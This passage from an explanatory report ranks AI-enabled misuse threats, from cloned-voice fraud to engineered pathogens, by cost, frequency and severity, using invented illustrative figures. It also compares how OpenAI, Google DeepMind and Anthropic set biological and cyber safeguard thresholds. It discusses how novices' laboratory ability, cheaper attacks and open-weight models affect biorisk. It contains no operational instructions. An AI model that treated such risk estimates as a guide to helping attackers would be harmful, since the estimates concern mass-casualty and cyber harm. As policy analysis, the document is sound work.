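OpenAI's equivalent of the lower level is "High", which means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied it as a precaution to ChatGPT agent and then to GPT-5's reasoning model, although it had no definitive evidence that the GPT-5 model met the definition. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High.

These classifications need not conflict with the trial, because the developers tested newer models and set the level at which safeguards become sensible, while Hong and colleagues measured what novices finished. A planner who wants a cautious upper estimate of the share of would-be attackers who are capable can start from the developers' judgements. One who wants a central estimate should start from the trial's result and raise it to account for a year or more of AI progress.

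Outsiders have questioned how developers make the harder judgement. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, Anthropic's conclusion on Mythos 5.1 depends mostly on exercises in which people tried to get expert-level help from the model and judged its strategy and ideas to be inadequate. These exercises are slow, and their results depend on who takes part. MCNAIR wants independent assessors to check the judgement.

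Safeguards may also protect for less time than the forecasts suggest. The experts who expected them to cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% assumed that the strongest models would stay under their developers' control, but open-weight models are only months behind. Checks by companies that make genetic material to order avoid this weakness because they work whichever model the customer used.

### The number nobody can measure

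Researchers can measure the share of people able to do the work by repeating the Active Site trial with each new generation of models. The most important unknown is how many people would start an epidemic if they could, which no trial can measure. DHS's 2006 bioterrorism assessment relied on experts' probabilities instead, which the National Research Council criticised for not accounting for what terrorists want.

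The forecasts imply an estimate of this number. In the second survey, the risk rose by about 0.02 percentage points for every extra percentage point of novices who could do the laboratory work. If all novices could do it, the extra risk would be about 2% a year, or one successful attacker every 50 years. The same calculation with GovAI's figures gives 8.5% a year, or one every 12 years, but this is an upper limit because part of GovAI's increase comes from help with planning.

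The table puts these rates into the pool formula beside the invented figure of two willing people a year.

| Basis | Willing attackers a year | Yearly chance if 0.1% are able | Yearly chance if 5% are able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second survey | 0.02 | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| GovAI | 0.085 | 0.0085% | 0.42% |
| Invented example | 2 | 0.2% | 9.5% |

In every row, raising the able share makes an attack about 50 times as likely, but the final likelihood varies by a factor of almost 100 depending on the number of willing attackers. A planner can therefore have some confidence in the relative increase while knowing very little about the absolute likelihood.

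Past attempts narrow the uncertainty only slightly. If the two efforts that Bleek counted were the only ones from 1990 to 2020, they suggest about one attempt every 15 years, with a 95% range from one every four years to one every 130. The count also misses people who never tried because the work looked impossible. They might try if a biological attack became easier, as joyriders did after videos showed how to steal Hyundais and Kias.

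Waiting for better data isn't sensible either. If the yearly chance of an attack rose to 0.42%, there would still be a 96% chance of seeing none in the next ten years. A planner who ranks voice scams can correct a bad estimate within months, but a decade without a biological attack would be little evidence against a 50-fold rise in risk.

A more useful approach is to ask how many willing attackers would make a defence worth its cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a defence costs $5 billion a year and keeps the share of willing attackers able to cause an epidemic at 0.1%, when it would otherwise reach 5%. GovAI's figures imply damage of about $12 trillion per epidemic. The defence is then worthwhile if there is more than one willing attacker about every 120 years. The survey and GovAI both imply rates well above that, so the planner can go ahead with the defence without knowing the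 exact rate.

The answer can change if the defence is less effective. If it prevented only a tenth of the increase, because attackers could turn to a downloaded model, a willing attacker would have to appear about every 12 years for the defence to be worthwhile. That is roughly the highest rate consistent with GovAI's figures and four times the rate implied by the survey. The planner would then have good reason to look for a defence that doesn't depend on one company's model.

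### Ranking attackers by what they lack

The same method suits other attacks by small numbers of determined people, such as causing a blackout or using a radiological weapon. These attackers rarely lack money, so planners should ask what the attackers do lack and whether AI could provide it.

| Attacker | Already has | Usually lacks | Effect of better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Sometimes the will | Skill, equipment, access | Some help, so far mostly with early steps |
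| Organised group such as Aum | Will, money, staff | Skill | Possibly the largest |
| Insider | Skill, access | The will | Small |
| State | Money, skill, access | A reason to risk retaliation | Small for simple attacks, larger for new weapons |

An attacker who lacks only skill deserves more attention than one who lacks several things at once, which is why Anthropic's warning about well-resourced attackers matters. The Active Site trial tested unaided beginners, and no comparable trial has tested an organised group with money and time.

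A fall in attacker cost may hardly matter for states. Suppose, with invented figures, that four state groups each have a 0.5% chance of deciding to cause a blackout this year, and that AI raises their chance of success from 90% to 100%. The expected number of blackouts rises only from 0.018 to 0.02. A political crisis that made each group ten times as likely to decide on an attack would raise it to 0.2. Planners should therefore watch politics when the threat is a state and laboratory ability when it is a group like Aum. Controls on access and attention to colleagues in trouble do more against insider attacks than any limit on AI.

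For attackers who lack skill, planners need to check regularly which parts of the work have become easier. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* proposes that developers add warning levels between their main thresholds, each tied to a reduction in a particular bottleneck. For example, a developer could tighten its safeguards once a trial shows that beginners with AI finish a task that beginners without it rarely finish. Planners would be able to observe this signal without knowing how many people are willing to attack, and it could come before a model crosses the highest threshold.

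## Turning the estimates into a priority list

The estimates that planners have to rank together are of very uneven quality. An estimate for ransomware can draw on thousands of recorded attacks, while one for an engineered pathogen has to rely on a few surveys. The order of the priority list also depends heavily on which quantity the planner sorts by.

### Five scenarios, four orders

The table gives estimates for five misuse scenarios over one year. The figures are invented for illustration, although the harm figures for the worm and the pathogen are in line with estimates by Halstead and Righetti and by GovAI. One attack means one phone call, one mass mailing, one break-in or one release. The cost column includes only money and working time, as most published estimates do.

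| Scenario | Cost of one attack | Successful attacks a year | Average harm per success | Worst credible harm from one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice fraud | $50 ($20–200) | 50,000 (20,000–100,000) | $4,000 | $1 million |
| Mass phishing | $3,000 ($1,000–10,000) | 20,000 (10,000–40,000) | $20,000 | $50 million |
| Ransomware | $30,000 ($5,000–150,000) | 3,000 (2,000–5,000) | $1 million | $5 billion |
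| Data-destroying worm | $2.2 million ($200,000–5 million) | 0.05 (0.01–0.2) | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| Engineered pathogen | $500,000 ($100,000–1 million) | 0.001 (0.00002–0.004) | $12 trillion | $100 trillion |

Expected harm is the third column multiplied by the fourth. The next table ranks the scenarios in four ways, with 1 as the highest priority.

| Scenario | Cheapest first | Most frequent first | Expected harm a year | Worst credible harm |
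|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice fraud | 1 | 1 | 5 ($200 million) | 5 |
| Mass phishing | 2 | 2 | 4 ($400 million) | 4 |
| Ransomware | 3 | 3 | 2 ($3 billion) | 3 |
| Data-destroying worm | 5 | 4 | 3 ($1 billion) | 2 |
| Engineered pathogen | 4 | 5 | 1 ($12 billion) | 1 |

Cost predicts the order of likelihood fairly well here. The one error is that the pathogen ranks above the worm, because the dollar estimate leaves out hands-on skill, the lack of which stopped Aum Shinrikyo.

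Cost is much worse at predicting how much more often one attack happens than another. A phishing mailing costs 60 times as much as a voice call but happens only 2.5 times less often. A worm costs 73 times as much as a ransomware attack and happens 60,000 times less often. A single cost elasticity can't describe both gaps, since the first implies about 0.2 and the second about 2.6. Different people carry out these attacks for different reasons, and cost explains only part of the difference in frequency.

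Sorting by expected harm nearly reverses the order by attacker cost. Cloned-voice fraud falls from first to last, and the pathogen rises to the top even though the planner expects such an attack only once every thousand years. Ransomware is neither the cheapest attack nor the most destructive, but it comes second because it is common and expensive for its victims.

The ranges make this order much less certain. If the planner varies likelihood and holds severity fixed, expected harm runs from $2 billion to $5 billion for ransomware, from $200 million to $4 billion for the worm and from $240 million to $48 billion for the pathogen. Ransomware is worse than voice fraud and phishing across their full ranges, but the ranges overlap in the other eight pairs of scenarios. At the low end of its range, the pathogen would drop to fourth place.

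Reporting the probability at which two entries would swap places is more useful. The pathogen outranks ransomware if its yearly chance is above one in 4,000, because $3 billion ÷ $12 trillion = 0.00025. People who disagree about the ranking can then argue about whether the chance is above that number.

### Which quantity to rank by

Cost alone is enough to rank attacks when the same people could carry out all of them for about the same gain, as with several ways into the same kind of bank account. The planner then doesn't need to estimate how many fraudsters there are. No pair in the five-scenario table fully meets this condition. Voice fraud and phishing come closest because both attract people who want money from households, but a successful phishing mailing brings in several times as much as a successful call.

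When the pools of capable actors differ between threats, the planner also has to estimate how likely those actors are to attack. Suppose 1,000 groups could carry out ransomware attacks, 15% choose to, and each of those succeeds 20 times a year. That gives the 3,000 attacks in the table. Suppose also that 40 groups could release a destructive worm, and each has a 0.125% chance of doing so in a given year. That gives 0.05 expected releases a year.

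Now suppose AI makes both attacks cheaper. It triples the number of groups able to use ransomware, and the newcomers are half as willing to use it as the existing groups, so ransomware attacks double from 3,000 to 6,000. For the worm, AI multiplies the number of able groups by ten, but the newcomers are only a tenth as willing, because most criminals gain nothing by destroying data. The expected number of worms therefore nearly doubles, from 0.05 to 0.095. A planner who looked only at the number of able groups would have expected worms to become ten times as common.

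When the actors behind a threat are very rare, the planner should rank it by severity and set thresholds for action. The planner can check whether this applies by asking if the next ten years could correct a bad estimate. Ten years wouldn't be enough for an engineered epidemic, because even a tenfold error would probably go unnoticed. The planner therefore needs an earlier signal, such as a change in what beginners achieve in laboratory trials.

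The worm falls between these cases. At a rate of 0.05 a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 39%. That is too low to calibrate an estimate but high enough to make a likelihood worth recording. A sensible entry includes both a likelihood range and a threshold, such as the publication of an exploit that spreads without any action by the victim.

### From harm to spending

Some harms are easier to prevent than others, so the next dollar isn't always best spent on the largest one. The table compares three defences, again with invented figures.

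| Defence | Yearly cost | What it prevents | Harm prevented a year | Harm prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks delay large transfers to new payees | $40 million | A quarter of voice-fraud and phishing losses | $150 million | $3.75 |
| Offline backups for hospitals and councils | $200 million | A tenth of ransomware and worm losses | $400 million | $2 |
| Checks on orders of genetic material | $100 million | A tenth of the pathogen risk | $1.2 billion | $12 (range $0.24–48) |

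Voice fraud and phishing have the lowest expected harm of the five scenarios, but the defence against them beats the one against ransomware because it is cheap and covers both. The backups also cover two scenarios, which a planner who considered the threats one at a time would miss. If fraudsters found a way round the delay, the $150 million would shrink.

The checks on genetic material rank first or last depending on the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic, which nobody can measure. They rank above the bank delay if that chance is more than about one in 3,200.

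### Where developers draw the line

AI developers make their own priority list when they decide which model abilities need the strictest safeguards. Twelve companies had published policies on this by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The thresholds in these policies show how much weight each company gives to attacker cost.

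Google DeepMind once used attack costs directly to define its cyber thresholds. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025), a model reached one threshold if it could drastically reduce the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations, for example by automating them. It reached the other if it could help with high-impact attacks enough to cut their overall cost or the resources they needed by "an order of magnitude or more".

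Google DeepMind expected a model at the tenfold threshold to help fairly well-resourced attackers strike critical infrastructure and government bodies at lower cost, "potentially increasing the frequency of such attacks significantly". The number of extra attacks that a tenfold fall in cost brings depends on how strongly attack frequency responds to cost (the elasticity). The company also acknowledged that it was unclear how far its thresholds would translate into real-world harm.

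Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, released on 22 September 2025, replaced the two cyber thresholds with one. A model now reaches that threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The better-known version 3.1, released in April 2026, kept that wording and raised the recommended level of security for the model's files.

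Google gave only a general reason. In the announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to pick out the threats that need the strictest governance, and that it addresses risks in proportion to their severity. They didn't mention cost. Their explanation fits Google's removal of the threshold for poorly defended organisations, since attacks on them are common but each does limited damage. It doesn't explain why Google also dropped the tenfold figure for high-impact attacks.

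The new wording is closer to what a planner wants to know, but it is harder to test. Suppose AI cuts the cost of the worm in the five-scenario table from $2.2 million to $200,000. That 11-fold fall crosses the old threshold, and evaluators could establish it without knowing anything about who would attack. Under the new wording, Google has to estimate how many more worms there would be. If the expected number per year rises from 0.05 to 0.095, the added harm is $900 million a year. The framework gives no figure for "severe", so it is unclear whether that is enough.

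Google's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, two months after the change, still used cost as evidence. A cost estimate is better used as evidence than as part of the threshold, provided that Google's experts explain how they infer harm from savings.

Google also considers past attacks when deciding whether its safeguards are strong enough. If the data suggest that few people attempt a given misuse, Google allows weaker safeguards. That is reasonable for phishing, where new attack data would soon reveal a wrong estimate. For biological weapons it could be a serious mistake, because a decade with few or no attacks is likely even if the danger has grown tenfold.

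Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. The tier includes a level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but none for cyberattacks, so ordinary ransomware has no level of its own. A member of GovAI's staff welcomed the new tier in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but criticised Google for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm.

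#### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI does put a number on severity. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks an area of capability most closely if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path from the AI to the harm.
- Evaluators can measure the relevant ability.
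- The harm would be severe.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Cost is part of the fourth criterion, under which a harm can count as new if it could not previously be caused at that scale, "by that threat actor, or for that cost". A fall in cost can therefore make a risk eligible, but a cheap attack that does modest damage never qualifies.

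Of the five scenarios, only the pathogen clearly meets the criterion for severe harm. The worm comes close, with a worst case of $100 billion, while voice fraud, phishing and ransomware fall far short even in their worst cases. OpenAI still tracks cybersecurity because it applies the criteria to whole areas of capability rather than to single attacks, and an attack on many critical systems at once could do more damage than the worm.

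Severity also determines the order within an area. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because biological threats could do more harm. Ranking by past frequency would have put chemical weapons first.

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, and "Critical" if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical. Among other things, Astra had built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when its browser opened a file. It also needed far less computation than its predecessor, but the definition of Critical doesn't include running cost or the number of likely attackers.

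A threshold like this can lead to expensive action without any estimate of likelihood. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. The criteria may soon change, because OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that most of the document dates from 2023.

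Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, depend on whom the model could help and whether it could replace scarce experts. They include skill, the part of attacker cost that has mattered most in biology, but not the dollar cost of an attack.

| Developer and threshold | What a model must do to reach it | Role of attacker cost |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, cyber, February 2025 | Cut the cost of high-impact attacks tenfold, or drastically cut the cost of attacking weak targets | It is the threshold |
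| Google, cyber, since September 2025 | Add expected harm at severe scale | Evidence for the decision |
| OpenAI, cyber | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks (High) or exploit well-protected systems unaided (Critical) | One way for a risk to count as new |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological | Help someone with basic training make a known weapon (CB-1) or do the work of scarce experts (CB-2) | Through skill, not money |

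### Frequent harms or irreversible ones

All three companies reserve their strictest safeguards for rare, severe harms. Industry advice on cyber risk is similar: the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the leading developers, published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which describes threat modelling as typically starting from the most severe outcomes and cites the NotPetya worm as a precedent. A planner can reasonably object that this approach leaves the people AI is already hurting at the bottom of the list.

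One argument for putting frequent harms first is that there is better evidence about them. Voice fraud and ransomware have victims now, and defenders can find out within months whether a measure works, as British police did when they bought adverts about booter sites. Estimates for rare attacks are so loose that they can be used to justify almost any amount of spending. In the five-scenario table, the pathogen's expected harm varies 200-fold, so its priority depends on which estimate is used. Work on common attacks can also help against rare ones, since the backups that help a hospital recover from ransomware would help it recover from a worm.

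Those who put catastrophes first reply that a pandemic can't be undone, whereas a bank can refund a fraud victim. They add that waiting for evidence means waiting for the event itself. OpenAI similarly says that records of past use of its models help it understand existing risks, but that new kinds of severe harm may need significant safeguards before any such harm has occurred. Banks, police forces and security firms also already work against fraud, while only a few organisations can limit what a frontier model teaches a would-be bioterrorist.

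Small cases may be early signs of big ones, which would be a reason to watch the frequent harms closely. This works where attackers escalate, as when a ransomware gang moves from dental practices to hospital chains. It did not help with the anthrax letters of 2001, because there was no sign of them before the attack.

Much of the disagreement is about whether one large loss is worse than the same total spread over many small ones. Expected harm counts them equally, so one $12 trillion epidemic is equivalent to 60,000 years of voice fraud at $200 million a year. Most people would probably judge the epidemic worse, because a society can absorb steady losses but may not recover from a sudden one. Anyone who agrees should rank the pathogen higher than its expected harm suggests, but distrust of the one-in-a-thousand estimate is a reason to rank it lower, and the two adjustments can cancel out.

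A strict rule about irreversible harm can exclude slow damage. OpenAI's fifth criterion requires harm to be immediate or beyond remedy, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company's 2025 revision moved the risk of large-scale persuasion by AI out of the framework, to be handled by its usage rules and misuse investigations. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on LessWrong, objected that a developer needs to track such risks long before they become problems. Google, which has similar models, made the opposite decision five months later and added a threshold for harmful manipulation, although it called the threshold exploratory and expected the harm to develop more slowly than in other areas.

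It is better to keep two lists and divide the budget between them openly. One ranks frequent harms by harm prevented per dollar, and the planner updates it as results come in. The other ranks rare, irreversible harms by severity and gives each a threshold that triggers action. A single list forces the planner to compare a measured number with a guess, and the guess usually determines the ranking. The budget split should also depend on who is planning. A bank can delay transfers but can't screen orders of genetic material, and an AI developer has more influence over what novices can learn than over how quickly banks move money.

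How much to reserve for the rare harms is a value judgement, but the break-even figures can narrow it. With the invented defences above, a planner with $140 million could pay for both the bank delay and the checks on genetic material. A planner with only $100 million would have to choose between them, and should be able to say whether the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic is above or below one in 3,200.

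### Signs of a bad ranking

Someone who has to judge a finished ranking can spot several faults without redoing the estimates.

- The top entry is something nobody attempts, such as fooling image recognition with subtly altered pictures. If an attack has been cheap for years and the record is empty, the ranking should explain why, or the entry should move down.
- The cost is a single figure without a date. For AI-driven attacks a figure can be many times too high within a year, so each one needs a date, a range, the model used and the next review on the schedule.
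- The entries don't name an attacker. "AI-enabled hacking" could mean a teenager or a state, and no cost or likelihood fits both.
- The likelihood column is the cost column under another name. This happens when analysts turn an effort score into "likely" or "unlikely" without adding the number of attackers or what they want. A quick check is to look for an expensive attack with a high likelihood, or a cheap one with a low likelihood. If a long list contains neither, the two columns probably hold the same information.
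- A rare catastrophe ranks low only because it has never happened. The entry should give the highest yearly rate that the record allows.
- Small differences decide the order. If two attacks cost $200 and $400 and both ranges are wide, they belong in the same band.
- The list stays the same after a new defence, a leaked tool or the release of a stronger open-weight model. Attackers respond to all of these, so either the planner has checked and recorded that nothing moved, or nobody has looked.
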